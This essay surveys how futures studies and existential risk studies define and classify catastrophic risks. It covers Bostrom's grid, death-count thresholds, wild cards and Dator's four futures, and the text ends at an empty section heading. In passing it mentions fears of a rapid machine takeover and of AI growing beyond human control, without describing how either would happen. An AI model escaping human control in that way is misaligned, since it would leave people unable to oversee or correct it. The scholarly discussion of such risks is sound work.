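# How futures studies frames existential risks: climate change, cyberterrorism, pandemics and artificial superintelligence

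## Futures studies and how it came to study existential risk

Futures studies, also called foresight or futures research, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Its practitioners borrow from the social sciences, engineering and history, and they usually look further ahead than the one to three years of an ordinary strategic plan. They ask what is likely to continue, what could plausibly change, and what people would want. For some decades, part of the field has studied futures in which civilisation collapses or humanity dies out. Scholars now discuss many of these as existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks of destroying Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential.

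Futurists have several professional bodies. The World Futures Studies Federation, which is mainly academic, traces its origin to 1967. The Association of Professional Futurists dates from 2002 and serves people who do this work for a living. The Millennium Project, a think tank that started in 1996, works through groups of futurists in many countries and publishes the *State of the Future* reports. The University of Massachusetts opened a doctoral programme in the subject in 1969, and the Free University of Berlin runs a master's course today. Despite these institutions, some scientists still call the field pseudoscience, because nobody can test a speculative scenario for 2080 the way a chemist tests a hypothesis. Most futurists would answer that a scenario is not a prediction, a position the field took more than half a century to reach.

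### From one future to several

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, notes that *Anticipations* (1901) by H. G. Wells is usually considered the founding text of futures studies. Wells wanted a science of the future. He argued that if specialists each made forecasts in their own subjects, together these would form an ordered picture of the future, as certain as geologists' picture of the past.

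This approach assumes a single future that researchers should try to discover, and much of the work of the next sixty years had the same aim. In the United States, President Hoover's Research Committee on Social Trends projected past statistics forward from 1929. Ossip Flechtheim, a German political scientist, coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s for a new branch of knowledge that was to include a science of probability. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank that served the US military, did long-range planning for the Cold War.

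The ambition weakened in the 1960s. The writer Robert Jungk had complained in 1954 that the Americans were colonising the future. In the following decade, European scholars such as Bertrand de Jouvenel and Johan Galtung developed methods that gave human choice a larger role. Even at RAND, Olaf Helmer conceded in 1968 that there is "a wealth of possible futures" and that people can shape them in different ways.

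This change affects futurists' daily work. Those who believe in several possible futures try to find out which of them differ enough to matter, which ones people would want, and what could be done now that would work in most of them, rather than trying to predict a single future correctly. They also consider wild cards, which are sudden events with very large consequences that most people judged improbable beforehand. This approach is more useful for studying catastrophes, because a future with a probability of two per cent may be the one that most deserves attention even though it makes a poor prediction.

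### The basic tools

Suppose a port authority wants to know what its harbour should look like in 2050. It would probably begin by scanning trends. Staff would collect data on things like dock wages, the size of container ships, sea level and trade policy, under the headings futurists abbreviate as STEEP (social, technological, economic, environmental and political). They would also do what futurists call horizon scanning, which means looking for early signs of changes too new to show in the statistics, such as the first trial of a crewless freighter.

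Next the planners might write scenarios, which are structured accounts of how the future could unfold, usually written in sets. In the first, trade grows and the harbour expands. In the second, storms and higher water make the site unusable. In the third, factories move close to their customers and the harbour shrinks to a ferry terminal. The planners then consider how a decision they face, such as building a new sea wall, would turn out in each scenario, rather than choosing the likeliest one. One common scheme for such sets includes a collapse scenario, in which existing trends break down, alongside scenarios for a transformed society and a new equilibrium, so futurists who follow it must routinely imagine ruin.

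Delphi is a method of questioning experts that researchers at RAND devised in the 1950s. The experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. A port, for example, might ask twenty experts when crewless ships will carry half its cargo. In the first round, the answers might range from 2035 to never. The organisers share the range of answers, with reasons from both ends, and some experts change their answers in the second round, perhaps because one of them has pointed out that insurers will not cover a ship without a crew. Anonymity keeps the most senior expert from deciding the answer for the group. But the experts can still be wrong, and if they share a blind spot, they may converge on the same mistake.

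An image of the future is a shared picture of what is coming. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak made the idea central in *The Image of the Future*, published in English in 1961. Futures scholars hold that such pictures influence what people do now. If every family near the docks assumes the port will close, young people will train for other work, and the resulting labour shortage may close the port. Futurists therefore study such beliefs as causes, whether or not they are true.

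### How extinction became a subject

Wells also took up this subject early, publishing an essay called "The Extinction of Man" in 1897, four years before *Anticipations*. But Beard and Torres point out that until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on hardly any mechanism that could kill everybody, apart from the slow running-down of the universe. Nuclear weapons changed that, and scientists and philosophers were the first to raise the alarm. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

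*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, introduced a slower kind of disaster to the field. It used a computer model of the whole world in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another, so that growth in one can undermine another years later. The report concluded that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged. In some runs of the model based on other assumptions, the world levelled off without a collapse. The results were numerical scenarios, though many readers took them for a prophecy.

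*Risks to Humankind* followed seven years later. It was a report from the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that gave the US Congress early notice of the effects of technology. *Bibliography* (Baum, 2011), a list of 115 works on global catastrophes, names the futurist Joseph Coates as the report's first author and dates it to March 1979. The report probably grew out of work described in *OTA Priorities 1979* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a booklet from the same month. In 1978 the agency had asked more than 5,000 people which technological questions mattered most. It received 1,530 suggestions, took another 2,875 from the published literature, and reduced them to a list of 30 priorities. The same exercise led to three internal studies of method, one of them titled "Effects of Technology on Risks to Humankind". The agency planned to review risks at every scale, from the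 individual to the global, and to record each risk's intensity, the number of people it affects and how fast it is changing.

Only the title and date link that plan to Coates's report. The Office of Technology Assessment's catalogue, *OTA Publications*, does not list *Risks to Humankind* under March 1979, which would fit an internal working paper. If the two belong together, the first futurist survey of the subject placed human extinction at the far end of a scale that starts with personal accidents. Coates kept to that way of thinking. He spent much of his career as a consulting futurist, with 45 of the Fortune 500 companies among his clients according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Joseph F. Coates, M.S*, and returned to the subject in the journal *Futures* thirty years after the report. *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth* (Coates, 2009) proposed a scale of devastation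 by number of deaths and a timeframe that runs from now to the end of the Earth.

By then a separate field, existential risk studies, had grown up alongside. Beard and Torres date it from a paper that Bostrom published in 2002, and they divide its history into three waves. Scholars of the first wave hoped for a technologically transformed, "posthuman" future and counted anything that would rule it out as a catastrophe. They sorted risks by cause and looked for ways to stop each cause from leading to disaster. The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to find out how to do the most good with available resources. Many of its members reasoned that most people who will ever live will live in the future, so protecting the long-term future may matter most. They call this view longtermism. They also brought in money, new research centres and a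 readiness to assign probabilities to almost anything. The third wave owes much to researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy. They look less at single triggers, such as an asteroid, and more at the systems a trigger would hit, asking, for example, how fragile the food supply is and who depends on it. They share no single ethical theory. Beard and Torres add that the waves are not schools, that none of them replaced the one before, and that many scholars have moved between them. They write as participants in the field, and Torres's work belongs to the third wave.

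### The special issues

Futures scholars and existential risk scholars came to publish in the same journals. In 2009 the journal *Futures* devoted an issue to human extinction, and *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) introduced it. The contributors largely used methods from futures studies. They wrote extinction scenarios, one group offered a framework for writing them, and Bruce Tonn, an American policy scholar, analysed what people believe about humanity's future. The general view was that killing every human would be difficult, but that an unlikely combination of several risks might do it.

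Tonn edited the next issue, in 2015, with Seth Baum, who had compiled the 2011 bibliography and founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They wanted the issue to be more practical than the 2009 collection. The institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* summarises the issue's eleven articles, several of which deal with survival after a catastrophe. Nick Beckstead doubted that refuges for small populations would be worth their cost compared with other ways of reducing the risk. Baum and two co-authors thought that refuges could help if they met certain design criteria. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked at how to feed everyone from trees, other biomass or fossil fuels if something blocked out the sun. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, whose work was closer to the older tradition of studying images of the future, found significant concern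 about threats to humanity among citizens of four English-speaking countries.

In an editorial partly reprinted in Baum's *Introduction* (2020), Baum and Tonn listed six names then in use for the subject, from "existential risk" to "survival research", and called futures studies "especially active" in it. As editors of a futures journal, they had reason to say so, but Baum's 2011 bibliography supports the claim. Twenty of its 115 works appeared in *Futures*, far more than in any other journal. Tonn wrote or co-wrote ten of those twenty, however, so a good part of the field's activity was his own work.

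Many of the papers in the 2018 issue of *Futures* began as talks at a conference organised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, the editors, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, wanted to widen a literature that had focused on single "knock out" events, and they recommended tools from neighbouring fields, including Delphi and horizon scanning. One paper proposed a group in the British Parliament to speak for future generations, and its three authors launched the group in January 2018.

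A year later the journal *Foresight* printed ten papers from a two-month research programme in Gothenburg. Their subjects ranged from islands as refuges to the values of a superintelligent machine. The authors disagreed with one another. For example, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argued against the idea of a very rapid machine takeover, which other contributors feared. A Swedish radio journalist who visited the programme was surprised at how happy everyone seemed. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) answered in *Guest editorial* that the participants thought the problems were serious but not unsolvable.

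Over those ten years, scholars of existential risk took over the editing from futures scholars. By Häggström and Rhodes's own account, they did not yet have an established discipline, and the futures journals gave them peer review and an audience. A paper in *Futures* is therefore not necessarily an example of futures thinking. Many of the people who wrote about extinction there were philosophers, engineers or risk analysts who might have written much the same paper for another journal.

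### What is on the lists

Neither field has an official list of existential risks, and lists vary by author and year. The 2009 issue covered nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. In 2015, Baum and Tonn gave supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war and global warming as examples. In the *Foresight* issue, Torres used three headings: environmental degradation, increasingly powerful and available weapons, and artificial intelligence. Beard and Torres list causes ranging from gamma-ray bursts to extraterrestrial invasion but leave out nuclear war, though they discuss it for several pages elsewhere.

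Climate change, pandemics and artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field) are still common entries on lists of existential risks, and nuclear war is usually included too. Cyberterrorism, meaning attacks through computer systems that aim to cause serious harm or fear for a political or ideological end, also appears, but its place is less certain. Beard and Torres name it among the disasters that are becoming more frequent, but not among the things that could wipe out humanity.

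## What makes a risk existential

Whether cyberterrorism counts as an existential risk depends on what "existential" means, and people use the word loosely. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a large academic catalogue for the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". They had to discard whole groups of the 3,437 results, such as papers on the existential risk an illness poses to a patient. Arnscheidt et al. (2025) point to other work that applies the concept to individuals, communities or states.

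Scholars who study threats to the whole of humanity define existential risk more narrowly than others do, but they also disagree among themselves. Some define it by the number of deaths, others by whether humanity could ever recover. Under the second definition, a disaster that kills billions may not count if humanity could recover, while a peaceful society may count if humanity could never recover from it.

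### Bostrom's definition and grid

The term in its present sense comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition refers to "intelligent life" rather than humans, so our descendants could be very unlike us without any catastrophe having happened. "Permanently" rules out every disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills. Including "potential" extends the definition to cases where nobody dies early.

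He reached this definition by sorting risks in a grid by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member. He adds probability separately, after placing risks in the grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

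The column headings "terminal" and "endurable" are both a little misleading. A terminal outcome need not be deadly. Bostrom's examples for a single person include severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison, because both leave the victim little chance of the life they wanted. He also classes some horrific outcomes as endurable, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

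In 2013 Bostrom added more levels to the grid. Scope now extended beyond "global" to "pan-generational", which means affecting all future generations, and "crushing" replaced "terminal". He also reworded the definition to cover premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable future development. The word "desirable" shows that the definition depends on some view of what is good.

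A risk can count as existential even if it later proves impossible, because Bostrom uses probability in the subjective sense, as the best estimate anyone could make at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. He also counts all-out nuclear war, since it might destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Someone who thinks most of the world would probably survive such a war can still agree. A smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, does not qualify in his view.

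### Definitions that count deaths

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covers a wider class of events. They loosely describe a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not count, but one that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage would, even if some region escaped unharmed. The editors deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Baum (2009), in his *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, keeps only the upper figures and treats them as a rough threshold instead of a clear example.

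The thresholds are lower than they sound. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so 10 million deaths is the normal toll for two months. The financial threshold also shrinks relative to the world economy as it grows. When the book came out, 10 trillion dollars was about a sixth of annual world output, and today it is less than a tenth.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, is usually credited with a much higher threshold, the death of about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today). The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of everyone alive, which is well above the 10 million threshold but below a tenth. The stated purpose of the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report* (2025) is to raise awareness of such dangers and encourage countries to cooperate against them. The exact figure hardly matters for that purpose, since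 most governments could not handle an event near either threshold alone.

Coates's scale of devastation only ranks disasters by deaths, so he did not need a threshold. He combined the scale with a timeframe because he thought that writers on astrophysical catastrophes paid too little attention to when these would happen and what anyone could do to prepare. An asteroid due in ten years and the death of the Sun might both kill everyone, but only the asteroid requires urgent preparation. Coates also added a set of questions for policymakers, so he evidently meant his scheme more as an aid to decisions than as a definition.

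Futurists have also used the looser phrase "strategic threats to the survival of humanity". It appears in the Millennium Project's *Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2021). In September 2021 the heads of the Millennium Project, the World Futures Studies Federation and the Association of Professional Futurists asked the United Nations to look into setting up an Office on Strategic Threats. The letter gives two examples, artificial intelligence that grows beyond human control and a weakening of the magnetic fields that protect life on Earth, but it doesn't define the phrase or set a threshold. About 200 people endorsed it, including several from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A petition doesn't need a definition, and a vague phrase may even have helped this one collect signatures. But "survival" suggests extinction, which is only one of the outcomes Bostrom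 had in mind.

### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows that extinction is hard to define, even though it looks like the simplest of the three. She starts with the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out some day whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. It would also not be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species, were replaced by equally intelligent and sentient successors, or all moved to other planets. She ends up with the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Sentient" is her addition to Bostrom's wording, and it could matter. If the only minds left were machines that felt nothing, a literal reader of Bostrom might say that intelligent life had survived.

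Greaves rejects even this version as a full definition of existential catastrophe, because scholars in the field worry about other outcomes that seem to them about as bad. One is a collapse without recovery, in which a nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. Humanity might last for another million years in that condition.

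Humanity can also lose its potential without a collapse. An oppressive regime with advanced technology might take control of the whole world for good. Or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer. Bostrom has a milder case as well, a society that settles into a fixed pattern and stops developing. (He sorts all these outcomes into four classes, from sudden extinction to the slow erosion of what we value.)

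Bostrom's definition includes the word "permanently", but other scholars sometimes leave it out. Jehn and colleagues report that people commonly define existential risk as the risk of extinction or of something of similar magnitude, and one of their examples is a "long-lasting" global dictatorship. A dictatorship that fell after 500 years would presumably fit that description, but it would not fit Bostrom's if the world recovered afterwards.

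### Four test cases

The table compares the definitions by applying each one to the same four cases: the Black Death, a disaster that kills 90 per cent of humanity but permits recovery, a world tyranny that never ends, and a stable society that never develops further.

| Definition | Black Death | 90% die, then recovery | Permanent tyranny | Stable society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction, in Greaves's wording | No | No | No | No |
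| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars | Yes | Yes | Only if it kills or destroys enough | No |
| A tenth of the world's population | Borderline | Yes | Only if it kills enough | No |
| Coates's scale of deaths | High | Near the top | Depends on how many it kills | At the bottom |
| Threats to survival, in the Millennium Project letter | No | Unclear | Probably not | No |

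Bostrom's definition and the 10 million threshold give opposite answers in every column, unless the tyranny also kills enough people to meet the threshold. Existential risks are often described as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks, which is accurate enough for nuclear war or an engineered plague. The description also fits the tyranny if one uses the loose wording about human well-being rather than the figures. It does not fit the stable society, which harms nobody's well-being but is still an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

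The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people and, by one estimate, a tenth of the world's, which is almost exactly the higher threshold. Bostrom names it among the disasters that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He means that it did not decide the long-term fate of the species, and that seems right. But he also says that such disasters had no significant effect on the total amount of human suffering, which makes sense only if the total includes a very long future.

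A disaster that killed 90 per cent of humanity would be far worse than anything in recorded history. It would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. Many readers will find it absurd not to call such an event existential. Bostrom would reply that his grid separates disasters that end the human story from terrible episodes within it, and leaves open how much we should do to prevent either kind. One may accept this and still think "existential" is a poor word for the distinction. Greaves has some sympathy with a different objection to the word, that many of the cases it covers have no obvious connection with anything's existence.

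A definition based on death counts could miss the tyranny, because a regime could keep everyone alive, watched and miserable for a million years without killing anywhere near 10 million people. Any definition that relies on permanence also has a weakness. Greaves imagines an observer writing shortly after such a takeover. The observer would naturally call it an existential catastrophe but could not know that the regime would last, and if it fell after thirty years, the label would turn out to have been wrong. Partly for this reason, Greaves goes on to consider definitions based on expected value, which weigh the value of each possible future by its probability. Under such a definition, the takeover can be an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, because it greatly lowers the expected value of the future.

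Futures scholars have most reason to disagree with Bostrom about whether a stable society would be a catastrophe. He lists a "static social equilibrium" among the ways humanity could permanently fail, because he measures potential by development towards a posthuman condition. This would include a world where five billion people live in peace and good health, and nothing important changes for as long as the Earth can support them. In futures studies, a new equilibrium is one of the standard scenarios, and some people would choose it. For readers of *The Limits to Growth*, the hopeful model runs were the ones in which the world levelled off. That is not quite the equilibrium Bostrom describes, since a society can hold its population and consumption steady and still invent things. Even so, people in a futures workshop might choose a goal that is treated as a catastrophe in a paper on existential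 risk.

### Would the survivors recover?

The test case of the 90 per cent disaster assumes that civilisation recovers. In practice, nobody would know whether it would. Bostrom treats probability as subjective, so a serious chance that civilisation would never recover is enough to make such a disaster an existential risk.

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) grew out of a discussion that Baum led at the Gothenburg workshop in September 2017. The paper defines a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole future period in which it could exist, and distinguishes four types. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different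 course. In an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond the Earth.

On a trajectory view, the number of deaths does not determine whether a disaster is existential. The 800 million survivors of the same disaster might rebuild roughly what they had before, and their descendants might settle other planets, so that the disaster would seem brief a million years later. Or they might farm with hand tools until something drove them extinct. Only that last path is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though survivors might not be able to tell the paths apart in the first year.

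The definition of catastrophe is not entirely consistent. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's announcement, *View the paper "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization"*, describes catastrophe trajectories as those in which civilisation collapses, but the paper's abstract requires only significant harm. Many events, including the Black Death, have done significant harm without a collapse.

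Baum and colleagues also conclude that status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, mainly because of slow astronomical processes. The Sun, for example, will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. A society that never develops the means to leave will die with the planet, even if it is content until then. That extinction would be very premature compared with how long people might have survived by leaving, but not compared with how long they could have survived on Earth.

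There is little evidence about recovery. Medieval Europe lost between a quarter and half of its people to the Black Death and nothing like a collapse of civilisation followed, which is encouraging. But Baum (2018), in *Resilience to global catastrophe*, warns against relying on such cases. No past civilisation had tightly connected global networks, advanced science and technology or seven billion people, and he thinks these features make today's world more resilient in some ways and less in others. For example, trade can bring grain to a country whose harvest has failed, but it also means that a country may not know how to make its own fertiliser if shipping stops.

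Bostrom adds that survivors today would face a difficulty medieval survivors did not, because our ancestors built industrial society on coal, oil and ores close to the surface, and we have used up much of what was easy to reach. But he notes that survivors with good records of our technology would have an easier time than the people who had to invent it. It is hard to say which would matter more. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so any figure for the chance of recovery is mostly a judgement.

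### The dispute over "potential"

*Calamity Theory*, a book critical of existential risk studies, faults Bostrom in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* for setting the threshold so high that genocide, mass enslavement and plague do not qualify, which it calls callous. It argues that genocide should qualify even on Bostrom's own terms, because those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, which permanently limits human potential. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already experienced much of what others dread from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

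The chapter's criticism is partly unfair. Bostrom's grid does include genocide, in the terminal column, one row above existential risk. The chapter is also wrong to suggest that nobody would be left to confirm an event that met his standard. That is true of extinction, but a permanent tyranny would also meet the standard, and billions of people would witness it. Still, when Bostrom says that humanity recovers from a disaster, he means that some part of humanity does. A people destroyed by genocide does not recover, and a graph of world population will not show its absence.

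The objection to "potential" seems stronger to many critics, and it also applies to later definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the chapter also quotes a definition by Torres about using the resources of the cosmos to create what we value. The chapter argues that such definitions turn glorious posthuman futures from a possibility into a duty, so that anything less counts as failure. Someone who thinks that five billion contented people are a perfectly good outcome disagrees with Bostrom about what to aim for, not just about the size of the risks.

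Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which narrow futures count as existential disasters unless we know what is desirable, a problem he leaves unsolved. In his example, a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. Even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would then be an existential disaster, since almost everyone alive today would miss it.

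The usual reply is that every threshold depends on a view of value, even those that look neutral. Counting deaths gives each death equal weight and ignores the misery of survivors, while counting dollars treats a flood in a rich city as worse than the same flood in a poor one. People can even dispute how bad extinction would be. Greaves explains that it is enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, because extinction removes the well-being of all later people from that sum. This is less clear if what matters is how events affect particular people, since people who never exist have nothing to complain about. Those who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness may not think extinction is bad either, and some writers believe other animals would be better off without us. Bostrom says his definition assumes that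 it is not worse to be alive.

The reply is correct, but the definitions are not equally easy to defend. People with very different views agree that 10 million deaths would be terrible. Far fewer agree that a peaceful society that stops inventing things would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so a definition that includes it needs more defence. But dropping lost potential altogether would be a mistake, because the definition would then also exclude the permanent tyranny. Greaves observes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to count such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

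She also suggests, without claiming to prove it, that a definition based on lost potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one based on lost expected value. If so, nobody can work out how much potential a society has lost without first deciding how good its possible futures are. Baum and colleagues leave that decision to the reader. They say that whether people today should act to change the long-term path of civilisation depends on both empirical and ethical factors, and that only some ethical frameworks make doing so especially important.

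## Wild cards, collapse and megacrisis

Futurists have mostly sorted catastrophes by how they begin, rather than by how they end, as Bostrom's definition does. They therefore have separate terms for a sudden shock (wild card), a general breakdown (collapse) and a convergence of several crises (megacrisis). Few of the people who coined these terms were thinking mainly of extinction. They wanted to help towns, companies and governments cope with surprises, most of which are much smaller. Some of the terms still describe extinction quite well, though others are a poor fit.

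### Wild cards and weak signals

According to Surf Wiki's *Wild card (foresight)*, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and two partner organisations first defined wild cards in 1992 as developments or events with a relatively low probability but a likely high impact. The term comes from card games, where a wild card turns up rarely and can change the result. The American futurist John Petersen popularised the idea with his book *Out of the Blue* (1997). He kept both criteria and also thought of wild cards as events that arrive fast.

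Wild cards are a very broad category and can include welcome events. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023) reviews the literature for people who manage forests and other natural resources. Bengston's examples include the 1910 fire season in the western United States, which influenced American wildfire policy for decades, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that many people credit with starting the modern environmental movement. He treats existential threats as a special type of wild card, distinguished by their extreme impact. Coates similarly put small and total losses of life on one scale.

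A wild card is an event, whereas a weak signal is evidence, usually fragmentary, that such an event may be coming. Some wild cards have no weak signals, and others have many that nobody can interpret at the time. Bengston recounts that there were signs of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but somebody would have had to pick a few meaningful ones out of thousands and connect them in time. Weak signals can also come to nothing. The first trial of a crewless freighter, for example, may or may not lead to an industry. Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues (2004), in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, proposed a system for organisations to manage wild cards. The title presumably mentions improvisation because an organisation that misses the signals has to work out its response as events unfold.

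A single wild card may have a low probability, but the chance that at least one will happen can be high. Suppose there are a hundred independent wild cards, each with a one per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance that none happens in a year is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one will happen in nearly two years out of three. Over fifty years, even a single one of these events has about a 40 per cent chance of happening. Bengston reports that people consistently underestimate how often wild cards occur, and notes that several major forest plans in the United States leave them out.

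The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen would drop low probability from the definition of a wild card. In her view, a wild card is momentous and fast, but it may have been quite likely all along. *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* (Hiltunen, 2006) suggests in its title that such events can surprise people who missed the gradual change behind them. For example, a bridge may rust for thirty years and collapse in an afternoon, which would surprise the drivers on it but not an engineer who had measured the rust. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, reports Hiltunen's finding that many supposed wild cards were in fact gradual changes.

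### Markley's four types

Oliver Markley, an emeritus professor of foresight at Houston, tried in 2011 to make the definition account for this kind of blindness. He added a third criterion, credibility, which roughly means whether non-experts believe in the event. Hines sets out the four resulting types.

| Type | Probability | Impact | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High | High |
| II | High | High | Low |
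| III | High | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High | High |

Type I is the classic wild card, an event that nearly everyone accepts could happen and would matter, but considers unlikely. In Type II, experts think the event likely, but most other people have not heard of it or do not believe it. In Type III the public has heard the warning and is arguing about it, and in Type IV the argument is over. An issue can move through the types as awareness grows, as in Hines's example of climate change, which he placed at Type III when he wrote.

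Hines calls Markley's new criterion a stroke of genius, and it explains how an event can surprise a society whose own experts predicted it. In April 2020, Richard Slaughter called the coronavirus a "known" wild card in his introduction to *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies 2020*, which he edited with Hines. The phrase makes sense under Markley's definition, though it sounds odd under the classic one.

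Type IV is harder to accept as a wild card. If an event is likely and important and everyone expects it, it is a problem that people have not dealt with. Hines wonders whether the word suits any type but the first, and Markley used "STEEP surprises" in the title of his paper after a suggestion from the journal. One reader of Hines's blog went further, arguing that even a Type I event stops being a wild card once somebody has identified it and estimated its probability, because it is then an ordinary risk to monitor and insure against. Another reader, from emergency management, thought the first thing to ask was whom the event would surprise. That seems right, because once credibility is added, whether an event is a wild card depends on the audience as well as the event.

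Bengston sorts wild cards by how well anyone could detect them in advance. Those "in plain sight" have precedents or clear warnings, and experts usually know that they will come, though not when. Those "on the horizon" give few or no signs, but somebody with imagination, suitable methods and some luck might think of them. Nobody can foresee those "over the horizon", which are like the events that the statistician Nassim Taleb named black swans. No list of existential risks can include an over-the-horizon wild card, since listing it would mean that somebody had foreseen it, so the lists may well have gaps that nobody can identify.

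### Collapse as one future among four

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, started out with the belief that good data and models would reveal the one true future. He then kept meeting forecasts that contradicted one another, although each made sense if one accepted its premises. So he began to collect images of the future, from government plans, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, explains how he came to sort them all into four groups:

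- Continued growth is the official view of nearly every modern government. The economy keeps growing, and the purpose of schools and public offices is to help it grow.
- Collapse is a breakdown from any cause, such as war, climate change, a pandemic or a failure of will. It leads either to a "lower" stage of development or to extinction.
- Discipline means that people give up growth, because they think it harmful or impossible to sustain, and organise life around survival, fair shares or a religious or cultural ideal.
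- Transformation means that technology, especially artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, changes all life into a new "posthuman" form that spreads beyond the Earth.

In a 1998 article quoted by IFTF, a forecasting institute in California, Dator admits that any such scheme "does violence" to the richness of the images it sorts.

In Dator's workshops, participants live in one of the four futures. The organisers tell them to suspend disbelief and make the best of the world they are in. Each group discusses which of today's problems have gone, which new ones have arisen, how probable the future is and how close it is to the one they would choose. Then they name five things people should do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent its bad ones. In August 2006 Dator's colleagues did this for a project on the sustainability of Hawaii. They used objects, sounds and actors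 to turn four large rooms into different versions of the islands in 2050, and led more than 500 citizens through two of them for 45 minutes each.

Dator insists that collapse is not the worst case. Many people would be glad to leave the economic rat race, he writes, and every disaster has winners as well as losers. Dator (2014) goes further in *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures*, presenting the end of cheap energy, of a benign environment and of continued growth as welcome. The paper ends with a scenario by Michael Miller, a graduate student, in which the complete collapse of Hawaii's political economy gives the islands a chance to become self-sufficient. Dator has a practical reason for this cheerfulness, because for most of his career, he says, clients refused to think about collapse at all, and people who expect only horror are unlikely to plan for what comes afterwards.

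The approach works for a town that loses its only factory, but not for extinction, which Dator also counts as collapse, because nobody would be left to find a good way of living in it. He seems to concede this in his own examples. In a set of futures he wrote for students of space exploration, the collapse future has a long depression, rising seas, terrorism and walled cities for the rich, but plenty of people survive. Even short of extinction, talk of winners and losers tends to favour the winners, because they are the ones who can later describe what happened.

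He also holds that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. He gives no evidence for this, and taken literally it would put the chance of collapse at 25 per cent for any community. The claim makes more sense as a rule of fairness that keeps a workshop from spending all its time on the future its sponsor prefers.

Two of Dator's four futures, collapse and discipline, could qualify as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition if they became permanent. Discipline could qualify because a disciplined society might never develop further. Dator regards none of the four as good or bad in itself, and the participants decide which one they want. The same technology can also appear under more than one future. He lists Ray Kurzweil's hopeful book on machine intelligence under transformation, and Bill Joy's essay "Why the future doesn't need us", a warning about robots and other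 new technologies, under collapse.

### The megacrisis survey

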